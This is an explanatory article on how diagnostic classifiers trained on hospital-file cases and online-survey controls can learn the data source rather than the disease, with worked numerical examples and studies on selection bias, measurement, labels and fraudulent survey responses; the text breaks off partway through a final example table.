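# Selection bias in diagnostic models trained on hospital patient files and online survey controls

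## Hospital cases, online controls and the question a diagnostic model must answer

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses information about a person to estimate whether they have a particular disease. Most such models are classifiers. Their developers collect records from people whose diagnosis doctors have already settled, and a learning algorithm searches those records for patterns that separate people with the disease, called cases, from a comparison group without it, called controls. The label is the answer that developers train the model to give, here diseased or not diseased.

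Cases and controls often come from different sources, such as hospital files for the cases and an online survey for the controls. Every difference between the hospital files and the survey answers is then associated with the diagnosis, so a model can score well by detecting which source a record came from.

Econometricians took up a version of this problem decades ago because people choose whether to answer their surveys. Researchers in medical machine learning have studied it less. For *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) searched PubMed for risk prediction and machine learning and found 14,023 articles. Adding "selection bias" or "participant bias" to the search left 138, and only three of those discussed the problem and offered a solution.

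### Features, scores and thresholds

Researchers first turn each record into a fixed list of numbers, called features, that an algorithm can process. Grigull, Mehmecke and colleagues (2019), in *Common pre-diagnostic features in individuals with different rare diseases*, did this with a questionnaire developed at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Each person answered 53 questions on a scale from 1 ("completely false") to 4 ("completely true"). Adding age and gender gave 55 numbers per person. Coding the symptoms, test results and prescriptions in a hospital file can produce a similar list.

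The model outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that developers read as the probability of disease. Someone then has to choose a threshold. The model flags everyone who scores at or above it and clears everyone below. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-diseased people it clears. The counts below come from one of the Hannover comparisons, between 90 people with pulmonary hypertension or cystic fibrosis and 90 people without a rare-disease diagnosis.

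| | Rare disease (cases) | No rare-disease diagnosis (controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 79 | 12 |
| Model clears | 11 | 78 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |
| Share correct | Sensitivity: 79/90, or 88% | Specificity: 78/90, or 87% |

Both percentages move with the threshold. A lower one catches more of the sick and also flags more of the others. The AUC (short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any single threshold. It is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random control, counting ties as half:

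AUC = P(case score > control score) + ½ P(case score = control score)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. It is calculated from the scores, so it can't be worked out from the four counts in the table. Grigull and colleagues report an AUC of 0.948 for this comparison. With 90 people on each side, there are 8,100 possible pairs of a case and a control, and this AUC means that about 7,700 of them are in the right order.

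A model with a higher AUC can still miss more patients. *Classifying Schizophrenia Cases by Artificial Neural Network Using Japanese Web-Based Survey Data* (He, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural network with logistic regression. The network had the higher AUC, 0.86 against 0.78, but at the default threshold of 0.5 the network caught 56% of the cases and logistic regression caught 63%.

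None of these measures shows why the cases scored higher. A model that had learned to recognize the symptoms of a disease could produce the same table as one that had learned to recognize hospital paperwork.

### Why researchers combine two sources

Archives hold many confirmed patients and few other people. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012) used a research archive with complete interview answers for 891 people with autism and 75 without. Classifying everyone as autistic would have been correct for 92% of them, and any estimate of specificity from that archive would be based on only 75 people. *Crowdsourced privacy-preserved feature tagging of short home videos* describes two other autism classifiers with the same shortage, one trained on archived records of 1,319 autistic children and 70 controls, and the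 other on records of 2,870 and 273.

Healthy people are easy to find online. *Issues in the Adoption of Online Medical Care* drew its respondents from a Japanese panel of 13 million people, who join to earn points they can exchange for cash or electronic money. The survey took the first people to answer, within set limits for age and sex. For *Risk factors associated with acquiring gastrointestinal infections in UK international travellers*, a market research company recruited the paid controls in five days.

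Online panels seldom offer confirmed diagnoses. He and colleagues took both their groups from one company's panel and had to rely on self-reports. They approached 5,584 panel members who had reported schizophrenia; 3,256 replied, and only 223 gave the required answers to four screening questions. A team with access to hospital files therefore has good reason to take its patients from there and recruit only the healthy group online.

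The source of a record is the place and procedure it came from, such as the hospital archive or the online survey. Provenance covers all the recorded facts about a record's origin: source, date, form, device and recruitment route. Complete nesting means that all cases come from one source and all controls from another. Its opposite is overlap, where each source contains both cases and controls.

Research on telling autism from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) offers an example of overlap, because both diagnoses appeared in both data sources, though in very different proportions. Duda, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Use of machine learning for behavioral distinction of autism and ADHD*, used archived score sheets from 2,775 people with autism and 150 with ADHD. *An Autoencoder-Based Deep Learning Classifier for Efficient Diagnosis of Autism* summarises a follow-up study that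 added an online survey covering 248 people with autism and 174 with ADHD.

### The Hannover questionnaire and its nearest relatives

Recruitment seldom fits these definitions neatly. Grigull and colleagues wanted a tool that would prompt family doctors to consider a rare disease. They interviewed patients and parents at length about the time before the diagnosis and condensed the interviews into their 53 questions. People with an established rare disease could then answer on the web or on paper. The team reached people with chronic or psychological disorders through the university hospital's departments. It also contacted patient advocacy groups and set up a Facebook page linking to the web form. The team received 1,763 questionnaires, about three quarters of them through the web.

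The team set 608 aside: 349 from online respondents who gave no diagnosis, 225 that were incomplete and 34 from healthy people. That left 758 people with a rare disease and 397 others. The accuracy figures therefore excluded healthy respondents, and the comparison groups were made up of patients. Of these 397, 149 had chronic conditions such as asthma and 48 had psychosomatic disorders. The team grouped the remaining 200 under non-rare diseases, but a footnote describes them as people who felt ill and had no conclusive diagnosis despite an intensive workup.

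This comparison is harder and more realistic than one between sick and healthy people. The label is somewhat uncertain, though, because a person whom doctors cannot diagnose may have an undetected rare disease. Recruitment route was also partly related to diagnosis, because hospital departments were a channel for recruiting the comparison patients. The article gives the share of web responses only for all respondents combined, so readers cannot tell how much the use of web and paper forms differed between the groups.

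The accuracy figures, including an average sensitivity of 88.9% for rare disease, come from tenfold cross-validation on 440 of the questionnaires. The researchers divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been tested. Every test questionnaire therefore came from the same recruitment campaign as the training questionnaires. Grigull and colleagues also ran the tool on the remaining 715 questionnaires, but did not publish those results in detail because confirmed diagnoses were lacking. They acknowledge that people answered after learning their diagnosis, which might bias the answers, and they expected worse results under real conditions. Five years later, Brauner, Yao and colleagues, including Grigull, reviewed 16 studies of this general kind in *Patient-Oriented Questionnaires and Machine Learning for Rare Disease Diagnosis*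 (2024) and concluded that nobody had yet investigated such tools in everyday medical practice.

We know of no published study that took all its cases from hospital files and all its controls from an online survey. The nearest match is probably Coswara, an Indian collection of breathing, cough and speech recordings for COVID-19 screening. It covers 674 infected people, 1,819 uninfected people and 142 who had recovered (Bhattacharya, Sharma and colleagues, *Coswara*, 2023). More than 95% of the infected people joined through hospitals and health centres, and the team also shared the website link on social media. Although recruitment varied, all participants used the same website and recorded the same nine sounds. *Multi-Modal Point-of-Care Diagnostics for COVID-19 Based on Acoustics and Symptoms* describes a diagnostic model built on data from 1,411 Coswara participants.

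A German study of adult ADHD had no online controls but came much closer to complete nesting. *Use of machine learning to classify adult ADHD and other conditions* (Christiansen, Chavanon and colleagues, 2020) included 385 people with ADHD from an outpatient clinic in Marburg, 135 people with obesity who were candidates for weight-loss surgery in Hannover, and 517 people with gambling problems from a national survey, gambling venues and addiction services. The 592 controls were a convenience sample in Marburg, and the researchers asked them only whether they had ever received a psychiatric diagnosis.

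All four groups filled in the same 26-item form, and the model sorted people into the right group 80% of the time on test data. Each group was recruited differently, so this accuracy could reflect differences between the conditions, differences in recruitment or both. For example, sex was one of the three most important features for recognising the gamblers, 80% of whom were men, compared with 38% of the controls. Christiansen and colleagues attribute this to gambling problems being more common among men, which is plausible, but the control group was also disproportionately female, as they say volunteer samples usually are.

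Other teams recruited controls with closer ties to hospitals. *A fast online questionnaire for screening mental illness symptoms* (2022) compared 3,828 psychiatric outpatients in China with 984 medical staff and students. *Patient's Experience in Pediatric Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* (2017), which describes an earlier Hannover questionnaire on immune deficiencies in children, included healthy children and children in hospital with another disease among its controls. The children in hospital are a bridging sample, a group that breaks complete nesting. Online respondents who have the disease would be another.

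### Selection bias, confounding by source and poor transfer

People often run three problems together when they criticise such studies, and the remedies differ.

Chauhan and colleagues define selection bias as a mismatch between the study population and the target population that arises because some people were more likely to be selected than others. The target population is the people on whom the model is meant to be used. In what follows, x is a person's features, y is the label, and s = 1 if the person enters the study. If s is independent of both x and y, there is no selection bias. If s depends only on x, some kinds of people are under-represented, as when the young answer surveys more readily than the old. If s depends only on y, the proportion of cases in the data differs from that in the target population. If s depends on both, the relation between features and disease in the sample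 can differ from that in the target population, and correcting for this requires additional recorded information that explains who was selected. Selection usually depends on both when hospital cases are combined with online controls, because hospital files over-represent some kinds of patients and survey panels over-represent some kinds of healthy people.

Confounding by source arises when a record's source predicts whether it is labelled a case or a control in the data set. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) write that besides the disease, a model can pick up the technical means of acquisition, the way a study chose its subjects, and background traits such as age, sex and ancestry. A record's source is a proxy for all of these, including those nobody recorded. In their data set of 5,814 mouse skull scans from 23 studies,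 a neural network given the scans distinguished mutant mice from controls with 87.2% accuracy, while a simple rule that used only the study each mouse came from reached 87.4%. The network's accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that it had learned anything about skulls, though the comparison does not prove that it relied on the study.

A model transfers poorly when it does worse on the target population than it did in the study. In experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data, Chauhan and colleagues found that selection bias alone could cause a large drop in performance. Confounding by source can also cause a drop. Performance can fall without either problem, as when a model trained on a fair sample from one country is used in another where patients differ. The usual check for poor transfer is external validation, which tests a finished model on people from a setting that supplied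 no training data. Checking for confounding by source calls for within-source evaluation, which measures how accurately the model distinguishes cases from controls within the same source. This is impossible under complete nesting, because no source supplies both cases and controls.

Drawing cases and controls from the same source does not remove every difficulty. He and colleagues recruited both groups from the same company's panel and gave them the same questionnaire, but controls had to report no mental illness, past or present, no hallucinations and no psychiatric treatment. Comparing clearly ill cases with clearly healthy controls can make a model look more accurate, which is called the spectrum effect. The risk is particularly high in a two-gate design, in which researchers recruit cases and controls by separate rules. In a single-gate design, everyone enters by one set of rules before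 the diagnosis is known.

### A hypothetical clinic

Suppose a team wants a model to help a specialist clinic recognise a disorder. The team takes 300 patients with the disorder from hospital files and 300 healthy people who answered an online survey. It converts all 600 records to the same list of features and trains a classifier on them. This is a two-gate design with complete nesting, because every patient comes from the hospital files and every control comes from the survey.

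The target population is the people whom doctors refer to the clinic. Some will have the disorder, and the rest will have a different complaint that was troubling enough for a referral. Few of the rest will resemble a healthy volunteer on a survey site. The clinic's staff need to know which of the referred people have the disorder, but the 600 records contain nobody who was referred and turned out not to have it. They can only train a model to separate hospital patients with the disorder from healthy survey respondents. The model may do this by telling hospital files from survey answers, which is of no use at the clinic because everyone there arrives by referral.

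Such people can be recruited. *Evaluating the Accuracy of the Frysian Questionnaire for Differentiation of Musculoskeletal Complaints* (2025) describes a Dutch rheumatology department that developed its model on 728 newly referred patients, using only the answers they gave before seeing a specialist. The department then tested the model on 373 patients who visited the clinic several years later.

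## How hospital files and online answers come to differ

The hypothetical clinic's 300 hospital patients and 300 survey respondents would differ in many ways before anyone trained a model. Different kinds of people end up in hospital files and in online surveys, and hospitals and websites collect information differently.

### Entry to the hospital file

People with a disease usually appear in a hospital file only after they have noticed something wrong, seen a doctor and been referred. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* (2007) lists severe symptoms and the hospital's reputation for treating a disease among the influences on admission. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (2023), Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues report that money, transport and distance also matter in the United States. They add that sicker patients have more data in their records,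 so keeping only well-documented files selects sicker patients. The resulting data set contains severe cases with long records and few people with mild disease.

Other illnesses also raise the chance of admission. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) showed that two conditions can be associated among hospital patients even if they are unrelated in the general population. His example was gallbladder disease and diabetes. Epidemiologists now call this effect Berkson's bias.

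Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 have the disease a model is meant to detect, 10,000 have diabetes, and the two are unrelated, so 100 people have both. People with only one of the illnesses have a 20% chance of having a hospital file. People with both have a 36% chance, because each illness can independently lead to admission (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36). People with neither have a 2% chance.

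| | People in the town | Chance of a hospital file | People in the hospital files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and diabetes | 100 | 36% | 36 |
| Disease only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Diabetes only | 9,900 | 20% | 1,980 |
| Neither | 89,100 | 2% | 1,782 |

Diabetes is unrelated to the disease in this town. Of the 216 people with the disease in the hospital files, 36 (17%) have diabetes. In a representative online survey of people without the disease, 10% would have diabetes. A model trained on these two groups would wrongly learn that people with diabetes are more likely to have the disease. If the team took its controls from the hospital files instead, 1,980 of the 3,762 (53%) would have diabetes, and the model would wrongly learn that people with diabetes are less likely to have the disease.

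Weiskopf and colleagues use invented data on gout and rheumatoid arthritis to show how large the distortion can be. Among all 10,000 patients in their example, rheumatoid arthritis was equally common with and without gout, a risk ratio of 1.0. Among the 1,427 who attended the rheumatology clinic, the ratio was 0.11, as if gout protected people from rheumatoid arthritis. The ratio stayed at 1.0 when selection depended on only one of the two conditions. Taking cases from a hospital therefore creates a false association only if a second characteristic also affects admission, as many do.

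Strict rules about diagnosis can introduce the same bias. Weiskopf and colleagues give the example of researchers who count a case as gout only if a doctor has confirmed it by drawing fluid from a joint. Rheumatologists do this more often than family doctors, so the rule mostly selects rheumatology patients. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (2020) describes a similar problem in data on people who got a COVID-19 test, often because they had symptoms.

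Many patients have also started treatment by the time a team reads their files, and deleting drug names from the data does not remove every sign of it. Matsunaga, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical, Psychiatric, and Social Comorbidities of Individuals with Schizophrenia*, analysed the same Japanese survey respondents as He and colleagues. Among the men, 34% of those with schizophrenia reported soft stools, compared with 18% of the others. Matsunaga and colleagues suspect laxatives, which patients take because antipsychotics cause constipation. They also suggest that antipsychotics increase appetite, which may help explain why more of the patients were overweight. A model can use weight and bowel habits as signs of treatment, but a new patient who has not started treatment will not show these signs.

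### Entry to the survey

An online survey reaches people who have internet access, see the invitation and want to answer. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released data from 11,894 users of My Heart Counts, a heart-health app from Stanford University. Only people with an iPhone could take part. The median age was 39, 77.1% were men and 82.4% were white. If a team used these app users as controls for patients from a heart clinic, age alone would probably separate many of the cases from the controls.

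Online recruitment also affects which patients take part. Matsunaga and colleagues think their respondents with schizophrenia were younger than Japanese patients in general, partly because the survey missed people in hospital, many of whom are elderly. A hospital archive would include those people. Patients with the same disease can therefore differ in age, education and severity of illness depending on where a team finds them.

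How a study recruits participants can matter as much as whether it uses the internet. Sankey-Olsen, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting COPD Through Speech Analysis*, recorded 48 Danes with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing difficult, and 48 people without it. They recruited most participants in person, at activity centres, "lung cafés", fitness groups for people with COPD and choirs for people with lung disease, and fewer through Facebook groups and email. A person who sings in a choir is probably fitter than a patient on a ward and may have better breath control, which matters because one task was to hold a vowel. Most people at the events were women, and women made up 41 of the 48 people with COPD and 36 of the 48 controls.

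Recruitment can strongly tie a background trait to the diagnostic label, as it did in a study of a remote test for Parkinson's disease. Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, collected data from 251 people through a website. Of the 39 Black participants, 33 (85%) were in the Parkinson's group, compared with 51 of the 185 white participants (28%). This large gap almost certainly comes from recruitment. The team tried to reduce it by duplicating records from non-white controls, which balances the numbers but adds no new people.

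People may answer a health survey because they are interested in health or because they are paid. Few data sets record these motives, though both can affect the answers. Someone who volunteers out of interest may exercise more or know more about symptoms than a neighbour who ignores the survey. Payment brings in people who would not otherwise have answered, and some of them will want to finish quickly. When a team only reads hospital files, the patients have not chosen to answer a survey.

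### Measurement

The same person's hospital file and online answers would still differ. Arrow, Resnik and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Use of Online Self-Report Questionnaires*, came close to testing this. In Maryland, 54 people completed a depression questionnaire at a clinic and again online at home on the same day. Some had schizophrenia or depression, and others were healthy. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

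Trained raters also interviewed the participants and scored their depression on two clinical scales. The online answers correlated with those scores at 0.66 and 0.73. For psychotic symptoms, a different online questionnaire correlated with the raters' scores at 0.62. Moving the questionnaire online apparently changed the results less than replacing the patient's answers with a clinician's judgment, although some of the larger gap arose because the clinical scales contain different questions.

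Arrow and colleagues regard these correlations as support for monitoring patients online. The correlations are weaker support for combining two sources, because a constant shift does not affect a correlation. If clinicians scored everyone three points higher than people scored themselves, the correlation could still be 1, but a model comparing clinician-rated cases with self-rated controls could use those three points to tell them apart. Autism and ADHD researchers faced this kind of difference when they combined archived score sheets with online answers.

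Small differences in wording can change what a feature means. In OpenMHC, "hypertension" comes from a question about whether the person is being treated for high blood pressure. Someone with untreated high blood pressure can truthfully answer no, though a doctor would record the diagnosis in a hospital file. "Sleep duration" comes from a question about how much sleep people think they need, which may be very different from how much they get. Units can differ too. American users entered cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre and British users in millimoles per litre, so the American number for the same level is about 39 times as large. Schuetz and colleagues converted the values and dropped those whose unit they could not determine.

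Converting hospital notes to a survey's response scale can introduce a subtler bias. Suppose the clinic's survey uses the four-point scale of the Hannover questionnaire. A researcher would code a note that a patient "sleeps badly" as a 4 and a note that sleep is normal as a 1. The notes rarely justify a 2 or a 3, but survey respondents often choose those answers. A model could then recognize many controls by their 2s and 3s, whatever the question was about.

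The device a person uses can also affect the data. In the Parkinson's study, people traced lines with a mouse or trackpad, pressed keys and did a memory test on their own computers. Tumpa and colleagues turned this into 79 features. Their random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.94 on held-out test data. In a separate analysis of bias, they found that the model flagged Windows users 0.48 times as often as Mac users, and left-handed people 0.54 times as often as right-handed people.

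Tumpa and colleagues point out that cursor resolution, sampling rate and delay differ between computers, so the same hand movement can produce different numbers. Recruitment may explain more of the gap between Mac and Windows users. The model caught nearly the same share of true cases on both kinds of computer, and its published accuracy figures imply that roughly nine in ten Mac users in the evaluation data were cases, against about four in ten Windows users. This is only an estimate, because the figures are averages over several runs, and the resampling of non-white controls also affected it. If it is about right, the model flagged Mac users more often mainly because a larger share of them were in the Parkinson's group. That would still be a problem, since a model could treat signs of which computer someone used as evidence of the disease.

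The handedness data are also odd because 75 of the 251 participants (30%) said they were left-handed, about three times the usual share of the population.

### Missing data

A blank field in a hospital file can mean that the patient did not have the symptom, that nobody asked, or that somebody asked and did not write down the answer. An online form can require an answer to every question, which leaves no blanks. If developers treat "blank" as a separate category, a model may be able to identify a hospital record from a single blank.

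Converting blanks to "no" hides the problem without solving it. Suppose that 30% of both cases and controls sleep badly, but doctors record this for only half of the patients who do. The hospital data will show bad sleep in 15% of cases, and the survey data in 30% of controls. A model would learn that bad sleep is evidence against the disease. Ten or twenty such symptoms could separate the groups well, even if none of them were related to the diagnosis.

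Records omit whole diagnoses too. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compared electronic health records with survey answers in All of Us, a large American research programme. For each of 37 conditions, the researchers calculated how many of the people who reported it had no record of it. They treated patients' answers as correct and counted each missing diagnosis as an error. Records were more reliable for people with better access to care. The gaps in a hospital file are therefore not random, and can be related to a patient's income or distance from a doctor.

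Data from wearable devices have the same ambiguity. Apple's health software does not mark missing data, so an hour without steps may mean that a person sat still or left the phone on a table. Schuetz and colleagues had to write rules to guess which. They also tested how the group changes when researchers clean the data by keeping only people with fuller records. Requiring at least 18 hours of estimated wear time a day reduced the group from 11,894 to 2,920 people and left it sicker. The share with hypertension rose from 25.9% to 29.4%, and the share with cardiovascular disease rose from 10.9% to 14.1%.

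### Labels

Hospital cases usually have a doctor's diagnosis, while online controls have usually just reported that they are healthy. In their COPD study, Sankey-Olsen and colleagues relied on self-reports for both groups and saw no medical records or breathing tests. They cite estimates that 60% to 86% of people with COPD are undiagnosed. Since the median age in both groups was 72, some controls may well have had the disease.

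By a rough calculation, about 8 of the 48 controls could have undiagnosed COPD. Suppose that 5% of people of this age have a COPD diagnosis and that three quarters of all people with the disease are undiagnosed. Another 15% would then have undiagnosed COPD, which is about one in six of the 95% without a diagnosis. A model that correctly recognized the disease in those eight controls would be marked wrong on all of them. The best model in the study was right about 67% of the time, and nobody can tell how much of the remaining error came from the labels. Most of the other differences between sources make a model look better than it is, but undiagnosed disease among controls will often make it look worse.

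The Danish team could have reduced this risk by leaving current and former smokers out of the control group, because they are more likely to have undiagnosed COPD. It kept them because most of the people with COPD had smoked, and with a control group of non-smokers, the model might have learned to detect smoking instead. Keeping them was probably the better choice. Breathing tests for the controls would have dealt with both problems, but they take time and money.

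To test how reliably people report their own diagnoses, Schuetz and colleagues compared app users' answers to the same question months apart. Agreement was 98.5% for diabetes, 93.1% for hypertension and 92.2% for sleep disorders. High agreement is easy to reach for an uncommon condition, because most people say no both times. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.85 for diabetes, 0.83 for hypertension and 0.70 for sleep disorders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Answers also matched what people said about their medication in 96.2% of cases for hypertension and 97.9% for diabetes.

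These good figures suggest that people rarely answer such questions at random, but the team acknowledges that the answers may still be wrong. Someone who has diabetes and does not know it will say no every time and will not report taking insulin. The problem is greater with schizophrenia. Matsunaga and colleagues warn that many people with the illness do not recognize that they are ill, so a survey will miss them.

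Hospital labels also contain errors. Weiskopf and colleagues note that diagnosis codes are sometimes wrong and more often missing. In Japan, according to He and colleagues, doctors diagnose some patients with schizophrenia only so that a prescription will pass the insurance review. Hospital files and online answers therefore contain different kinds of label error, so a team that checks only its hospital diagnoses will miss the errors among its controls.

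### Careless, fraudulent and automated answers

Some online respondents answer without reading the questions, some invent answers to get paid, and some are bots. Hospital files have errors, but they do not contain fake patients invented for a survey payment. In a data set with complete nesting, all the fake respondents will be controls.

In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, Hamovitch, McKellar and Wodchis (2026) examined a patient survey that ran in Ontario, Canada, from July to October 2023. Anyone with the link could answer and enter a draw for a 25-dollar gift card. The organizers shared the link by email and on social media, and paid for a Facebook advertisement in early October. Suspicious responses surged on October 10. The researchers looked for signs such as identical free-text answers, impossible postal codes and several surveys completed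 in the same second. By these criteria, 668 of the 1,154 responses (58%) probably came from bots.

The suspected bots chose the middle of the scale more often than the probable humans did and left fewer questions blank, an average of 5% compared with 13%. Answers to two questions about depression, one on low mood and one on loss of interest, had a correlation of 0.48 among the probable humans, as expected for symptoms that go together, but −0.33 among the suspected bots. If the suspected bots' responses had served as healthy controls, a model could have learned to associate middling, complete and contradictory answers with good health.

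Hamovitch and colleagues could not confirm which respondents were bots, and they accept that some of the differences may reflect the kinds of people who came through email or Facebook. But that would not easily explain why the correlation changed sign. Some of the probable humans were careless too, with 55 of the 486 giving conflicting answers about whether they had visited an emergency department.

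The Ontario survey was not unusual. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* (2026) describes a California health survey with 1.4 fraudulent records for every valid one. The fraudulent records showed more health care use and shorter waits for children's specialists than the valid ones. Asking for both age and year of birth, a common check, caught only one in five fraudulent records, and looking for duplicate internet addresses caught one in ten. Even the two best methods together missed about a quarter. Recruitment through social media is especially risky because possible respondents are unlimited and mostly anonymous, according to *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* (2026).

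AI has made false answers harder to spot. Reading the free-text answers worked well for catching them in Ontario in 2023, but it may not work now. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) cites a study in which people correctly recognized AI-written text only 40.45% of the time. AI agents can also complete entire surveys.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common AI responses might be by running a survey with built-in tests for AI on seven commercial platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five most effective tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. At the online rates, between 18 and 123 of 300 online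 controls would fail, depending on the platform. Not all of them would be AI, since a person who pastes in text can fail too. The tests may also miss people who write their own answers with some help from a chatbot.

An AI agent's answers probably won't resemble those of the Ontario bots. An agent that consistently plays a healthy adult could give very plausible answers, and a diagnostic model trained on them might learn to recognize how a chatbot describes a healthy person.

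### One survey panel with two sets of entry rules

Both groups in the Japanese schizophrenia study answered the same online questionnaire, so differences in wording and response scales cannot explain the results. But the groups entered the study in different ways, which Matsunaga and colleagues describe in more detail.

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,584 members of a disease panel who had reported schizophrenia | 28,000 people who had taken part in surveys on COVID-19 and tobacco |
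| Answered the entry questions | 3,256 (58%) | 6,656 (24%) |
| Mental illness | Current schizophrenia | None, past or present |
| Other conditions allowed by the entry question | Migraine, sleep disorder | Any condition except mental illness |
| Auditory hallucinations | More than a month, starting before age 60 | None |
| Psychiatric treatment | Allowed | None, past or present |
| Illegal drugs or alcoholism | None, past or present | None, past or present |
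| Age and sex | No quotas | In line with the whole panel |
| Included | 223 | 1,776 |

He and colleagues' neural network used 75 features and reached an AUC of 0.86. To find out which features it relied on, they shuffled the answers to one question at a time among the people in the test data and measured how far the AUC fell. Shuffling the use of sleep medication lowered the AUC most, followed by age, household income and type of employment.

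Sleep problems are common in schizophrenia, so sleep medication would probably have some predictive value in any sample. The entry rules very likely increased that value, although He and colleagues did not test this. People who take sleeping pills often have depression or anxiety, or have seen a psychiatrist. The rules excluded everyone with such a history from the controls, which removed many people who take these drugs but do not have schizophrenia, while the first entry question explicitly allowed cases to have a sleep disorder. The size of the effect is unknown. Only 1,776 of the 6,656 people who answered the control questions ended up in the study, but the entry questions did not remove all the others, because the team also selected for age and sex.

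The importance of age is more surprising, since the cases averaged 46 years old and the controls 44. The spread of ages differed much more, with a standard deviation of 9.3 years among cases and 13.5 among controls. If both groups had roughly bell-shaped age distributions, about 4% of the cases and 15% of the controls would be under 30. A neural network can learn that very young and very old respondents are usually controls, but basic logistic regression cannot, because it assumes that the odds of disease only rise or only fall with age. This may be one reason the network had the higher AUC. Schizophrenia does have its own age pattern, but here only the controls followed the age structure of the panel.

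Income and employment are harder to judge. Half of the men with schizophrenia were unemployed, compared with 15% of the other men. The illness makes it difficult to keep a job, but some of the gap could also come from who joins a disease panel or who answers a survey on tobacco, and the data do not show how much each contributes.

He and colleagues say that their model cannot distinguish schizophrenia from other mental disorders, and that people with depression often take sleep medication too. They plan to add people with other disorders in future work. The limitation is serious because they aim to estimate how many people in the general population have schizophrenia. That population includes everyone the entry rules removed from the controls, and a model that associates sleeping pills with schizophrenia is likely to count some of them as cases.

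## How a classifier learns the source instead of the disease

Training adjusts the hypothetical clinic's model until its scores separate the 300 hospital patients from the 300 survey respondents as well as possible. A short derivation shows what the trained model estimates and why more records from the same two sources cannot correct the estimate.

### The likelihood ratio and its two factors

Let x stand for a person's features, such as a full set of questionnaire answers. Then p(x | case, hospital) is the share of hospital cases who have exactly these features, and p(x | control, online) is the share of online controls who do. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio:

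L(x) = p(x | case, hospital) / p(x | control, online)

A ratio of 4 means that the features are four times as common among the hospital cases as among the online controls. If the study has equal numbers of cases and controls, Bayes' rule gives a probability of L(x) / (1 + L(x)) that a record with these features belongs to a case. Unequal numbers shift all the probabilities in the same direction but don't change their order. With enough data, a flexible classifier comes close to this probability, and no other way of scoring the records gives a higher AUC in the study.

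Everyone at the clinic has a hospital file, so its staff need to compare hospital cases with hospital controls, whom the 600 records do not include. Multiplying and dividing by the share of hospital controls who have these features, p(x | control, hospital), splits the likelihood ratio into two factors:

L(x) = disease ratio × source ratio

disease ratio = p(x | case, hospital) / p(x | control, hospital)

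source ratio = p(x | control, hospital) / p(x | control, online)

The clinic needs the disease ratio. The source ratio compares two groups of people without the disorder, so it reflects only where their records came from. If the source ratio were 1 for every set of features, the model would rank the clinic's patients as well as any model could.

The unknown share p(x | control, hospital) is in the denominator of one factor and the numerator of the other, so it cancels out of their product, L(x). Even a precise measurement of L(x) is therefore not enough for the team to determine either factor.

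A model that uses the source is not malfunctioning. A well-calibrated model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, so they have to reflect differences between groups in how common a disease is, as *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out for medical images. Under complete nesting, every hospital file belongs to a case, so a well-calibrated model that can recognize hospital files will give each one a probability of disease close to 1.

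### A symptom and a blank field

Suppose the model has only two features. Symptom A occurs in 60% of people with the disorder and 30% of people without it, in either source. Field B asks for the person's occupation. It is blank in 80% of hospital files and 10% of online forms, whatever the diagnosis. Within each group, the symptom and the blank are unrelated. The 600 records then fall into four cells:

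| Symptom A | Field B | Cases (hospital) | Controls (online) | Disease ratio | Source ratio | Product | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blank | 144 | 9 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 16.00 | 94% |
| No | Blank | 96 | 21 | 0.57 | 8.00 | 4.57 | 82% |
| Yes | Filled in | 36 | 81 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 31% |
| No | Filled in | 24 | 189 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 11% |

In the top row, the disease ratio is 2 because the symptom is twice as common in people with the disorder (60% against 30%), and the source ratio is 8 because blanks are eight times as common in hospital files (80% against 10%). The best possible model sorts the records in the order of the rows. To get its AUC, take the share of cases in each row and multiply it by the share of controls in the rows below, plus half the share of controls in the same row:

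0.48 × 0.985 + 0.32 × 0.935 + 0.12 × 0.765 + 0.08 × 0.315 = 0.889

This is a respectable score, but most of it comes from the blank field. The blank field alone would give an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the symptom alone.

At the clinic, field B is blank in 80% of everyone's files. If 10% of patients have the disorder, 1,000 of them divide up as follows:

| Symptom A | Field B | With the disorder | Without it | Share who have it | Model's probability |
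|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blank | 48 | 216 | 18% | 94% |
| No | Blank | 32 | 504 | 6% | 82% |
| Yes | Filled in | 12 | 54 | 18% | 31% |
| No | Filled in | 8 | 126 | 6% | 11% |

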